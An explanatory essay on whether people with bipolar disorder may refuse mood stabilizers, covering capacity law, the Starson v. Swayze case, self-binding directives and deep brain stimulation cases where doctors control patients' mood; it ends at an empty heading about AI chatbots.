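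Looking back seems fairer, because the person has seen how things turned out. Five of the six people Jacobs interviewed thought that mania had done them more harm than good. Those five had gone between two and 27 years without an episode, which they put down to medication. The sixth, James, did not share their view and had stopped taking his medication. So all six approved of the lives they were living. That may be because they had chosen well, or because people tend to adapt to what they have chosen.

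While Vivian was in hospital, her husband told her to take lithium or lose her children, and she took it. Twenty-seven years later she disliked her flat moods and missed being creative, but thought the choice had been clear because the children came first. A woman who had left her family and kept her highs might also have been content 27 years later, for reasons that seemed just as good to her. Hindsight is more useful for identifying bad choices than for confirming good ones. If a person regrets a choice whatever mood she is in, it was probably a bad one. Nina doesn't regret her highs when she is well, though when she is depressed she may regret every day she went without lithium.

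### Giving every mood some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the British philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how people should decide when their values will change, for instance if they have a child. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, each valuing the possible outcomes in its own way. He argues that the person should choose by a weighted average of those values rather than by one self's values alone.

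Suppose a woman's three moods score two kinds of life from 0 to 10:

| Mood | Life on lithium | Life without lithium |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 7 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 10 |
| Depressed | 9 | 1 |

If the weights of her well, high and depressed selves are *w*, *h* and *d*, the advantage of lithium is:

2*w* − 8*h* + 8*d*

Going without mood stabilizers is better only if *h* is greater than *w*/4 + *d*, where *h*, *w* and *d* are the weights given to her high, well and depressed selves. If she is never depressed, her high self needs just over a fifth of the total weight for going without to be better. If her depressed self has a tenth, her high self needs a little more than a quarter. These small shares are enough because her high self cares much more about the outcome than her well self does.

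Nina's well self prefers life without lithium, so her well scores are 5 with lithium and 7 without it, instead of the reverse. Lithium is then better only if *d* is greater than *w*/4 + *h*. If the weights are 0.6 for the well self, 0.1 for the high self and 0.3 for the depressed self, lithium comes out slightly better, although she opposes it both when well and when high. This is the only approach that gives her doctor an argument for treatment based on her own wishes, because it counts what she wants when depressed.

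The weights and the scores are both hard to establish. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in setting the weights, and it is natural to give more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one. But Nina has to set the weights in one of her moods, and she would feel close to different selves when high than when depressed. Weighting by time instead brings back the problem with duration, and treatment changes how long each mood lasts. The scores also have to mean the same thing in every mood, a problem Pettigrew takes seriously, and someone who is high may give everything a 10.

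### Binding a later self

A person who expects her wishes to change can try to decide in advance which ones should count. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The psychiatric version is called a self-binding directive.

The main argument for following the wishes a person held when well is that people need to control their lives over years as well as from day to day. Someone who drops her plans in every high may never finish a degree or sustain a marriage. Porter calls this long-term control self-determination at a wide scope. A doctor who follows a woman's earlier instructions is also less open to the charge of paternalism than one who acts on his own opinion of what is good for her. She usually knew what she was agreeing to when she gave them, because she had been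 high before.

Porter also describes the drawbacks of the contract. When others enforce it, the woman has to act against the reasons as she now sees them. She becomes passive towards her own earlier decision. Those weeks are hard to fit into the story of her life, and if she has many highs, they make up a lot of it.

The alternative is what Porter calls self-determination at a narrow scope. She keeps acting on her current values and arranges her life to withstand the changes. She might work part-time, take on artistic projects she can leave for a month, and keep friends who don't mind silence.

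This invites the objection that she is weak-willed. The philosopher Richard Holton understands weakness of will as revising one's intentions too readily, and Porter replies that what counts as too readily should depend on a person's circumstances. If a woman with bipolar disorder had to stick to her plans as firmly as everyone else, she would spend weeks on work that seemed pointless to her, and many of her plans would still fail. Eventually she might see no point in planning. This argument is persuasive about a half-written novel, but less so about a mortgage or small children, because other people bear the consequences when those plans change.

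A further objection is that the earlier self has no right to rule the later one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. In middle age, he begs her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably regard her promise as one made to the young man, from which the older man can't release her. But she would then be treating her husband as if he were two people and siding with the one who no longer exists.

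A husband who has promised his wife that he will get her treated when she is high is in a better position than the wife in Parfit's story, because the woman he promised will be back in a few weeks and can ask him whether he kept his word. This makes it easier to justify binding her to her earlier decision, but it still matters how freely she made it. A woman who signs because her husband has threatened to take the children, as Vivian's did, has made a choice, but it is doubtful that she should be held to it against her will years later.

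If Nina's wishes when well can bind her later self, she can also refuse treatment in advance. She could instruct her doctors to leave her hypomanias alone, and not to give her lithium when she is depressed, even if she asks for it. Many supporters of Ulysses contracts might accept the first instruction for mild highs. Hardly any would accept the second, because she would be suffering and asking for treatment. If they would enforce her contract only when it requires treatment, they are relying on their belief that treatment is good for her as well as on her authority over her own future.

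## When may a refusal of treatment be overruled?

A doctor who is sure that a patient would be better off on lithium still needs legal authority to give it to her against her will. Most legal systems allow this on two grounds. One is that she lacks decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical standard a person must meet for a refusal to be binding. The other is risk, which mental health laws define as danger to her own health or safety or to other people.

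The two grounds don't always permit the same things. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors detain someone with a mental disorder if hospital treatment is necessary for her health or safety or to protect others. They can then give her drugs for the disorder without her consent, even if she has full capacity. After three months, a second doctor has to approve if she still refuses. In Ontario, a finding of risk allows detention but not treatment. Except in an emergency, doctors can medicate a detained patient only if she consents, or if she lacks capacity and someone else consents for her. A dangerous patient who has capacity can therefore refuse every drug and remain detained for years.

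### The capacity test, step by step

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision

The law presumes capacity until someone shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities, and an unwise choice is not enough to show it.

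A man in a full mania who is offered lithium will have no trouble communicating a decision. He can probably retain what the doctor tells him, and he can usually understand it, unless he is too distracted to listen to the end. He mostly has trouble weighing it. Martin and colleagues' manic inpatients, for example, remembered their earlier manias but denied being manic. Someone in that state can recite the relapse rate without applying it to himself.

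Under Ontario's test, a person must be able to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Appreciating means applying the information to one's own situation and weighing it, so this requirement is similar to the English "use or weigh". Disputes tend to be about whether the person can appreciate the consequences. In a case before the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2025), the doctor conceded that his patient understood the basic information about his treatment, but argued that the patient could not appreciate what would happen if he came off the medication.

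Weighing is also the step where a doctor's own values can most easily influence the result. Anyone can check whether a patient remembers that lithium may harm the kidneys, but there is no agreed standard for how much weight she should give that fact. A patient who says she would accept another depression to stay off lithium has weighed that risk, while one who has had four depressions and says he can't become depressed again probably hasn't.

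Gareth Owen and colleagues (2008) assessed people soon after their admission to a psychiatric hospital in London. About 60% lacked capacity to decide about their treatment, including 97% of those admitted with mania. In a smaller London study, Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) found that 44% of 112 inpatients lacked capacity, and that incapacity was more likely in patients with mania, psychosis or poor insight. The link with insight follows partly from how capacity is defined, because a patient who doesn't accept that anything is wrong can hardly apply information about treatment to himself.

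These figures suggest that almost everyone who is manic enough to be in hospital fails the test. They don't apply to hypomania, which by definition doesn't require hospital care.

### Scott Starson's refusal

The best-known court case about refusing treatment for bipolar disorder is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but he had published several physics papers, one of them with a Stanford physicist, and other physicists were happy for him to call himself professor. From 1985 he was often in psychiatric hospitals, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

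In 1998 prosecutors charged him with making death threats. According to Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Treatment Delayed*, a court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered treatment, which Canadian criminal law allows for up to 60 days to make a trial possible. He responded well and stood trial. The court found him not criminally responsible because of mental disorder, and a review board ordered his detention for 12 months. His doctors then proposed antipsychotics, mood stabilizers and other drugs. He refused them all but was willing to have psychotherapy.

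Starson said that every drug he had tried had dulled his thinking and stopped him from doing physics, which he valued above everything else. He also objected to the drugs' intended effect. His doctors wanted to slow his racing thoughts to a normal speed, but he preferred his elevated state and had always considered normal "a term so boring it would be like death." He was generally very happy with his life, and drugs had made him miserable.

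His psychiatrists concluded that he lacked capacity. In January 1999 the Consent and Capacity Board, the tribunal that hears such disputes in Ontario, agreed, finding that he was in "almost total" denial of his illness and failed to appreciate what treatment might do for him or what might happen without it. Two Ontario courts sided with Starson, and in June 2003 the Supreme Court did too, by six to three.

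### The majority and the dissent

All nine judges agreed on most of the law, including that a patient doesn't have to accept his doctor's diagnosis and that his best interests have no bearing on whether he has capacity. The three dissenters thought the Board had applied this law properly to good evidence, while the majority thought it had not.

Justice Major, writing for the majority, held that a patient must be able to recognize that his condition affects him, but need not call it an illness or describe it in negative terms. Starson met this standard. He told the Board that he had shown symptoms that would be considered manic and wanted to stay in hospital to work through his problems with one of his psychiatrists. He also knew what the drugs were for, since he said they were meant to slow down his brain and his doctor broadly agreed. Nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood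 that he might get worse without them.

Major also distinguished between failing to appreciate something and being unable to. The Board had faulted Starson for not seeing how refusing treatment might affect his chances of release. But neither psychiatrist who testified had discussed this with him, so he might not have known. Major thought the Board should have asked why he failed to appreciate the consequences, because only a failure caused by the disorder counts as incapacity. He also thought the Board had let its own opinion of what was good for Starson affect the decision, and pointed to its remark that it viewed his situation "with great sadness".

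Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the dissenters, took that remark as ordinary sympathy. She thought the Board had ample evidence. When Starson's doctor tried to discuss the drugs' benefits, he answered, "None exist." His doctors said they couldn't get him to discuss medication as it applied to him. He expected to return to a life even better than before, and dismissed a longer detention as "a hypothetical situation that will not occur." In her view, asking him about further deterioration would have been pointless.

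The majority's account of the law seems better than its reading of the evidence. Major found no evidence that the drugs were likely to help, noting that only 60% of patients respond well to new treatment with antipsychotics. But a 60% chance would be a fairly good reason to try a drug, and McLachlin noted that earlier medication had reduced Starson's delusions. Starson's confidence about the future also resembles that of Martin and colleagues' manic patients, who expected everything to turn out wonderfully. Still, his doctors had to prove that he was incapable, and a hearing at which nobody asked him about a central risk is a weak basis for finding that they had.

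Major's standard matters beyond this case because it lets a person value an elevated mood and still have capacity. She can say her highs are the best part of her life, refuse to call them a disorder, and be entitled to turn down lithium, provided she can recognize that they affect her and understand what they may lead to.

### What happened to him afterwards

The judgment did not release Starson. He was in hospital because of the death threats, and after the ruling the criminal review board decided that he was still a significant threat to the public. An appeal court agreed.

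By February 2005 he believed that an imaginary son would be tortured if he ate or drank too much. His weight fell to 118 pounds and he was close to kidney failure. His psychiatrist again found him incapable, the Board agreed, and his mother consented on his behalf to antipsychotic injections, which began that May. By August he was much better. From July 2007 he was allowed to live outside the hospital, but he had to be readmitted that October and again the following March. Doctors stopped his medication in May 2008, after he asked for a new hearing about his capacity, and by September he was back in secure custody.

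### How commentators have judged the case

Much of the press and many lawyers welcomed the ruling as a victory for psychiatric patients. Solomon and colleagues, a group of lawyers and psychiatrists in Ontario, think it harmed the man it was meant to protect. They blame the province's law as much as the judges. Once a patient challenges a finding of incapacity, treatment can't start until every appeal is over. Even if the Supreme Court had sided with the doctors in 2003, they would have had to assess him again before treating him, because the case concerned his capacity in 1998.

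They also question Starson's main reason for refusing. His mother told a newspaper that he had written scientific papers only while on medication. If she was right, a tribunal could have tested his belief that the drugs prevented his work. But she wanted him treated, and nobody seems to have compared the dates of his papers with those of his prescriptions.

O'Reilly, Solomon and colleagues (2009), in *An Exchange of Views on What Constitutes Reasonable Review of Treatment Capacity*, looked for every Ontario case between 1990 and 2004 in which a court had upheld a psychiatric patient's refusal of treatment, and found six. Four patients, including Starson, were eventually treated over their objections after years in hospital, and all four improved enough to leave. A fifth had been detained for more than 25 years, almost entirely without drugs. The sixth, a woman called Neto, was the only one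 released without having to take the recommended drugs, and she later chose to start lithium.

Neto's case is the most relevant to bipolar disorder. Most of the other patients had schizophrenia or another lasting psychotic illness, and doctors later changed Starson's diagnosis to schizoaffective disorder. Manias usually end on their own, so a bipolar patient who refuses drugs has a better chance of recovering than someone with a lasting psychotic illness, though she may be detained for months and become ill again.

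O'Reilly and colleagues seem too confident when they call it reasonable to assume that Starson would have been free at least six years earlier if treatment had started in 1998. He had been in hospital some twenty times by then, he could not live outside until two years after treatment began, and he was readmitted twice within the following year. There is much stronger evidence that drugs helped him while he took them than that they would have kept him free.

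One proposal is to start treatment as soon as the Board confirms incapacity, as in Nova Scotia, even if the patient appeals. Some figures support this. At two Ontario hospitals in the 1990s, the Board and its predecessors overturned only five of 334 findings of incapacity, and the courts overturned none of the eight they decided. Patients who went to court and were eventually treated waited 253 days on average. But the low rate of reversal may mean either that doctors are usually right or that tribunals usually defer to them.

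Other Canadian provinces gave less weight to a detained patient's refusal in 2009, when O'Reilly and colleagues compared them:

| Province | Refusal by a detained patient with capacity | Refusal made earlier, when capable |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Binding | Binding |
| British Columbia, Newfoundland and Labrador | Not allowed | Not recognized |
| Saskatchewan | Not allowed | Guidance only |
| Alberta, New Brunswick | A tribunal can override it in the patient's best interests | A tribunal can override it in the patient's best interests |

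Stephen State, who replied to O'Reilly and colleagues in the same publication, thinks it odd that Starson was found not responsible for his threats but capable of refusing treatment for the disorder behind them. He concedes that this isn't strictly a contradiction, since the threats and the refusal happened at different times. They were also different decisions, and someone can show poor judgment in making threats and still understand well what a drug does to him.

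State also argues that the Board's 2005 decision let Starson's best interests influence what it presented as a finding of incapacity. Starson had said that being made normal would be worse than death, so a Board that cared only about his ability to choose might have let him die, and State is glad that it didn't. *The Supreme Court of Canada at the Limits of Decisional Capacity* similarly describes the case as haunted by the question of best interests. But the 2005 decision can be defended on capacity alone. Starson may have weighed the consequences when he said he would rather die than be made normal. He had stopped eating for a different reason, which was a delusion that he was protecting a son who didn't exist, and so he had not weighed the consequences of starving.

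### Self-binding directives

A self-binding directive, the psychiatric form of a Ulysses contract, goes further than an ordinary advance statement because the patient asks her doctors to act against what she says during a future episode.

A useful directive has to be specific. The patient and her clinician might agree that three nights of less than four hours' sleep, together with large purchases, should count as the start of an episode. They would also write down which drugs she accepts or refuses, which hospital she prefers, how long treatment may last, and who should be called. They need to choose the signs carefully, because a directive that relied on cheerfulness and loud music could get her admitted to hospital during a good week. Someone else, usually a partner or friend, also has to notice the signs and be willing to report her.

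Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, and the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, kept them. A person aged 16 or over who has capacity draws one up with the clinician responsible for her care. It sets out when compulsory care should begin, what kind of care she should receive, how long it may last and when it must end. An independent expert confirms that she had capacity when she made it. If the circumstances arise and she refuses care, a judge decides whether to authorize it. The aim must still be to prevent serious harm, so a directive can't authorize compulsory care for a good mood alone.

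A directive makes the most difference when the patient is becoming ill but still has capacity. It may then allow doctors to override a refusal that would otherwise be binding, which is why it is controversial. Once she has lost capacity, doctors can usually treat her on other grounds, and the directive is mainly a record of how she would like this done. Whether a person's earlier wishes should override her later refusal depends on the arguments about precommitment.

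### Advance choice documents in England

English law has no self-binding directive of this kind. Someone with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance, and that refusal binds doctors in general medicine, but doctors can override most such refusals if the patient is detained under the Mental Health Act. In 2018, an independent review of the Act recommended that people be able to record their wishes in advance choice documents. Parliament included these in the Mental Health Act 2025, which amends the 1983 Act, and the government planned to bring the reforms into force in stages over about ten years.

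The health service will have to tell people at risk of detention about these documents and help them write one. A patient can use one to list the drugs that suit her, explain what her highs are like, or ask for early treatment. Doctors must consider the document but need not follow it. They will generally need a compelling reason to give a detained patient a drug that she refuses while she has capacity, or that she validly refused in advance. The reform also tightens the grounds for detention by requiring a risk of serious harm.

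A bipolar patient in England could write, "Treat me even if I say no", and her doctors would have to read it, but it would give them no new power to treat her. If she still had capacity and didn't meet the conditions for detention, her later refusal would prevail.

### What people with bipolar disorder think of binding themselves

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives in an internet survey sent out through Bipolar UK, a charity. Of the 932 people who completed the survey in late 2017, 565 explained their view of directives in their own words:

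- 463 (82%) were in favour
- 37 (7%) were ambivalent
- 65 (12%) were against

Of those in favour, 411 gave as their main reason that their thinking and decisions become distorted when they are ill. This support for compulsory treatment is unusual because it comes from people describing a change they have seen in themselves. Those who were ambivalent mostly worried about practical matters, such as how to write a directive and whether services would follow it. Those against had similar worries, but some also thought their views when ill were valid, or that a directive would breach their human rights.

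If all 367 people who gave no written answer opposed directives, support would fall to just under half. People who complete a charity's survey may also trust services more than those who avoid both. The question was hypothetical and concerned severe episodes, so somebody could support a directive for mania and still want to be left alone when hypomanic. This may explain why so many people favour binding themselves when, in other surveys, quite a few would refuse to give up the disorder.

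### A capable person in a mild hypomania

Suppose the hypomanic teacher with the half-written novel refuses lithium. She describes her last depression accurately, agrees that another is likely, and says the novel is worth the risk. She passes every step of the capacity test, even if her doctor thinks she is being foolish. By the standard of the Starson majority, she doesn't have to agree that she is ill. If she insisted that she could never be depressed again, her doctor would have some reason to doubt her capacity, but one overconfident prediction is weak evidence.

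Risk is not a much better ground for treating her. In the United States, a state may not confine someone who isn't dangerous and can live safely in freedom. England's present law is looser, since a danger to her health can be enough to detain her, but a doctor who thinks she needs to be in hospital should probably diagnose mania rather than hypomania. But if she has been detained before and is now under a community treatment order, which sets conditions for living outside hospital, her doctor can recall her when she needs hospital treatment and there would otherwise be a risk of harm.

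Her refusal could also matter after the hypomania has passed. In Ontario, a wish a person expresses while capable binds whoever later decides for her, if it applies to the new circumstances. The wish can be spoken and need not be informed or carefully considered. If she says cheerfully at dinner that she never wants lithium again, and is manic and incapable a month later, her husband may have to refuse it on her behalf. She could guard against this by writing down, when well, which refusals she wants people to take seriously.

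She could also write a directive asking her doctors to end every hypomania at the first sign. A Dutch judge would then have to decide whether ending them early would prevent serious harm. The answer depends on how often her hypomanias turn into manias, and her own record of past episodes would be a better guide than any published rate.

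## Who decides how happy is too happy when mood can be set by a device?

A hypomanic patient who turns down lithium keeps a mood that began without a doctor's help, but in deep brain stimulation a doctor may produce the good mood and then has to choose how much of it the patient gets. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and run wires under the skin to a stimulator near the collarbone. A clinician then sets the strength of the pulses from outside the body and chooses which contact on the electrode delivers them. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, but also for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and, experimentally, for depression.

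### How stimulation lifts mood

There are at least two places in the brain where stimulation can raise mood. One is the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, which is involved in pleasure and motivation. Surgeons have implanted electrodes there in people with OCD. Another is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement. It is a common target in Parkinson's disease, but stimulating it can also make people manic.

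Brain stimulation can change mood almost immediately. The case report *What's in a "smile?"* describes a woman who became euphoric, and smiled on the side of her face opposite the active electrode, when surgeons stimulated the region of her nucleus accumbens. Both effects stopped when the current did. The effect of stimulation depends on the electrode's position as well as the strength of the current. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a woman with severe depression whose electrodes were in another area. The lowest contact did nothing at 9 volts, but the next one, half a millimetre higher, gave her a sudden calm at 6 volts, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring.

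Deep brain stimulation can also raise mood too far. Schermer's 2011 review, *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation*, gives rates of hypomania or mania between 2% and 28%. Doctors can usually correct these episodes by lowering the voltage, switching to another electrode contact or adding a mood stabilizer. But *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder who stayed manic long after the stimulation was turned off.

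### A man who wanted to be a little happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had eased his symptoms for several years. According to Nautilus, he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the man rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

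| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all, because he felt fine but wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall with events. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming for check-ups.

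Synofzik and his co-authors argue that doctors don't have to exceed established therapeutic levels when a patient asks them to, just as patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. The comparison is also weak because a cardiologist can choose a heart rate without asking whether the patient enjoys it, but Synofzik found his setting by asking the man how he felt. If he trusted the man's ratings enough to settle on 3 volts, he needed a reason to ignore them when the man wanted slightly more.

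Synofzik had reason to be cautious. Ratings from a single session show how a setting feels at first, but not how it feels weeks later. The usable range was also narrow, since a one-volt change took the man from no anxiety to a score of 7. Mania was a real possibility too. *A case of mania following deep brain stimulation for obsessive compulsive disorder* describes a young woman who became manic after stimulation in the same region. But the man had asked only to be a little happier, so a warning against permanent rapture didn't address his request. He asked at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, so Synofzik couldn't attribute the request to euphoria. Raising the setting slightly for two weeks, with a relative watching for signs of hypomania, would have provided some of the missing evidence about its longer-term effects.

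*How Happy Is Too Happy?* takes a more permissive general position than the refusal suggests. The benefit of a better mood comes in degrees, and a higher setting can turn a healthy pleasure into hypomania or mania. Doctors should therefore look at how a particular patient functions in each area of life at a particular setting. Diagnostic manuals use a similar test of impairment to separate hypomania from mania. The paper finds no convincing objection in principle even to stimulating healthy people to make them happier, but opposes it for now because nobody has shown that it helps, the risks are severe and the cost is high.

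Deep brain stimulation is expensive, at about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. That is a reason not to implant electrodes in a healthy person, but the man in Tübingen already had his. For him, a higher setting would mainly have meant replacing a $5,000 battery more often, with a small operation each time.

### A woman who was happy but no less ill

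The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, a pioneer of stimulation for psychiatric disorders, told a newspaper in 2007 about a young woman with OCD. Her compulsions hadn't eased after the operation, but at one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and switched it off. He thought doctors would otherwise be trading in happiness instead of relieving suffering.

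The contrast is less clear than he made it sound. Much of the harm of OCD is distress, so a woman who still washes her hands forty times a day but minds it less is suffering less. She had not asked for a luxury on top of good health.

Schermer, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, examined Denys's decision and found his reason insufficient by itself. Whether happiness is part of a doctor's job depends on what health is. If health is normal functioning, as Boorse holds, a patient who is happy but still has all her compulsions is no healthier. If it is the ability to reach one's most important goals, as Nordenfelt holds, she may be healthier, because happiness is a common goal. Doctors also already treat people for things that are not diseases, for example by prescribing beta blockers for stage fright.

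Schermer therefore doesn't think the line between treatment and enhancement (improving people beyond what health requires) can decide such a case, though she does think it matters for what doctors owe people. A surgeon who refuses to remove an appendix has failed in a way that one who refuses to reshape a nose has not. Doctors also have no special knowledge of what makes a life good. Neurosurgery is scarce, so the most impaired patients should come first. But scarcity matters little here because, as in Tübingen, the operation was over and switching the device off freed no surgeon for anyone else.

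Specialists who treat depression disagree about where treatment stops. Helen Mayberg, the neurologist who led the first study of stimulation for severe depression, told Frank that she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 and that the rest is up to them. She regards depression as an active pain that stimulation can quieten, and expects people stimulated in the reward system to keep demanding more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, who co-wrote the Tübingen paper, regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom, so he stimulates fibres of the reward system to add pleasure. He says he has never seen hypomania in these patients, and that too much current makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

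The trials don't show which of them is right. According to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, 10 of 25 patients improved significantly in one trial, but two larger trials stopped early because active stimulation did no better than the control condition.

In *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 43% of the researchers interviewed had ethical reservations about enhancement even if the dangers could be minimized. Some called it unnatural or "grotesque", which is more a reaction than an argument. Most of the interviewees' examples were about athletes, students and soldiers, whose situations are very different from that of a woman with OCD.

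*Unexpected Benefits that Challenge the Orthodoxy of DBS Outcomes* (2016) takes nearly the opposite view. It comments on *It's Like It's Not Her Anymore* (2016), the case of a shy woman with Tourette syndrome. Her tics partly returned after 15 weeks of stimulation, so the treatment had officially failed, but it had also affected her in ways nobody intended. The commentary argues that a benefit can be a proper one even if it came about by luck, and that the device is no worse than other tools people use to shape themselves, provided she can go on becoming the person she wants to be. The difficulty is that stimulation may also change what sort of person she wants to be.

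### Whether her happiness and her request should count

Schermer also doubts that Denys's patient was better off. She thinks a good mood should have a reason in the person's life as well as a cause in the brain, and this woman's life was as restricted as before. Schermer thinks a patient who understood this would probably conclude that the happiness added little, though she allows that artificial happiness might be better than realistic misery.

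But the woman presumably did understand it. She knew the device had caused her mood and almost certainly noticed her compulsions, yet she asked to keep the setting. Schermer's prediction about what an informed patient would want seems wrong about this patient. Requiring a reason also raises the same problem with unfounded misery as Sumner's theory, since the dread behind a compulsion has no good reason either.

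On autonomy, Schermer sides more with the patient. She doesn't think an improved mood makes someone unable to decide. If patients know how their outlook changed and identify with the result, she considers their choices their own, even if they would not have approved of the change beforehand, though others in the debate require approval in advance. But she adds that respect for autonomy protects people from unwanted treatment without entitling them to any treatment they want, since a doctor who had to follow every request would be only an instrument of the patient's wishes.

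That last argument works well for someone who asks a surgeon for electrodes, but less well for someone whose electrodes are already in and switched on, because Denys had to do something to the patient's brain to end her happiness. A doctor who maintains a device arguably remains responsible for everything it does, but that responsibility more easily justifies caution about a harmful setting than ending a harmless one that the patient likes.

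### Movement with mania, or a clear mind in bed

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a much harsher choice. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease was admitted with mania caused by stimulation of his subthalamic nucleus, which had begun three years earlier. He was chaotic and grandiose, had run up serious debts and could not make competent decisions. A mood stabilizer didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator's settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed.

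The doctors found no stimulation setting that let him move without making him manic. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. They judged him competent when the stimulation was off, and asked him then. He chose to be manic and able to move, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

Self-binding directives usually ask doctors to end a future mania, but this man asked them to maintain one. He accepted it so that he could walk and, as far as the report shows, not because it felt good. His doctors could respect the choice partly because the ward would contain the damage, which would not have been true of a manic man with access to his bank account.

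Stimulation can affect whether a patient has decision-making capacity and which option a capable patient prefers. Doctors can reverse these effects, and Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose deliberately using this reversibility to obtain more authentic preferences.

Being able to switch the device off and ask the patient again is an advantage over bipolar disorder, where a doctor may wait months to hear from the patient in another mood. But the patient's judgment isn't neutral with the device off. The man with Parkinson's disease made his choice while bedridden, when walking may have seemed worth almost anything. Denys's patient, asked with the current off, would have answered with her anxiety at full strength. If a patient gives the same answer in both states, the doctor can be fairly confident in it. If the answers differ, the doctor has the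 same problem as with Mr M., but finds out sooner.

Sometimes a patient made manic by stimulation refuses to have the settings changed. Schermer thinks doctors may change them anyway if the patient lacks capacity and is doing severe harm to himself or others, as long as they do no more than necessary. Once he is competent again, he can decide what happens next. She thinks dilemmas as stark as the Dutch one are rare.

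### Who holds the controls

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Ethical considerations in treating psychiatric disorders with deep brain stimulation), point out that people who take drugs can always cut down or stop against advice, while people with a stimulator depend largely on the doctor for its settings. They conclude that doctors must communicate especially well. They also hold that a doctor should follow a competent patient's wishes even against the doctor's own advice, including when the stimulation isn't working. In the case of Denys's patient, this would seem to favour leaving the device on, although they also require that the treatment be medically indicated.

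Many patients don't want to control the settings. For *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), Merner, Frazier and colleagues interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery, and again three and six months afterwards, about how much control they wanted. The wish for control weakened, though the researchers had expected it to grow. Among the 39 whose interviews they analysed in full, the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49% before surgery to 31% at six months, while the share who gave reasons for wanting none, beyond an on/off switch, rose from 54% to 77%. (Some gave both.) These patients were mostly thinking about tremor and stiffness, though, and someone adjusting his own happiness might feel differently. Merner and colleagues also cite a small study of people stimulated for depression or OCD, most of whom preferred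 to leave the settings to the clinicians.

The best-known warning against letting patients control their own stimulation is a 1986 case that Nautilus retells. Doctors gave a middle-aged American woman an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a control to use when her chronic pain was bad. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to the maximum and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, disturbed her heart rhythm several times and wore a sore into her finger. This is a single case, and she could turn her device up nearly to full power. A clinician could instead let a patient choose within limits, say between 2.5 and 3.5 volts, which might have satisfied the man in Tübingen.

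Newer devices may take the decision away from both of them. The 2026 review suggests that stimulation should ideally respond to changes in the patient's brain as they happen. Someone would have to decide in advance which brain states call for more current, and the patient might never know there had been a choice.

### How this differs from refusing lithium

A woman who refuses lithium can keep her mood if her doctor does nothing, and her doctor would have to treat her against her wishes to remove it. The man in Tübingen needed his doctor's help to get the mood he wanted, so a right to refuse treatment did not help him. This is the main reason a doctor can consistently accept her refusal and turn down his request.

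The doctor's responsibility also differs between the two cases. If the woman spends her savings during a hypomania, her doctor has at most failed to prevent it, whereas if the man had done so at 4 volts, Synofzik would have helped to cause it. That gives a doctor good reason to be more careful about creating a high than about leaving one alone, but it doesn't make the natural high any better for the person who has it. A mild hypomania and an equally strong mood from a stimulator can both lead to debts or to a good month at work.

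A doctor who controls a stimulator also can't avoid choosing a setting, since even 0 volts is one. Synofzik's choice of 3 volts was as much a decision about how happy his patient would be as 4 volts would have been. A psychiatrist who lets a hypomania run its course, by contrast, can say that she left her patient's mood as she found it.

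## How do present AI chatbots respond to users who are manic or have stopped medication?

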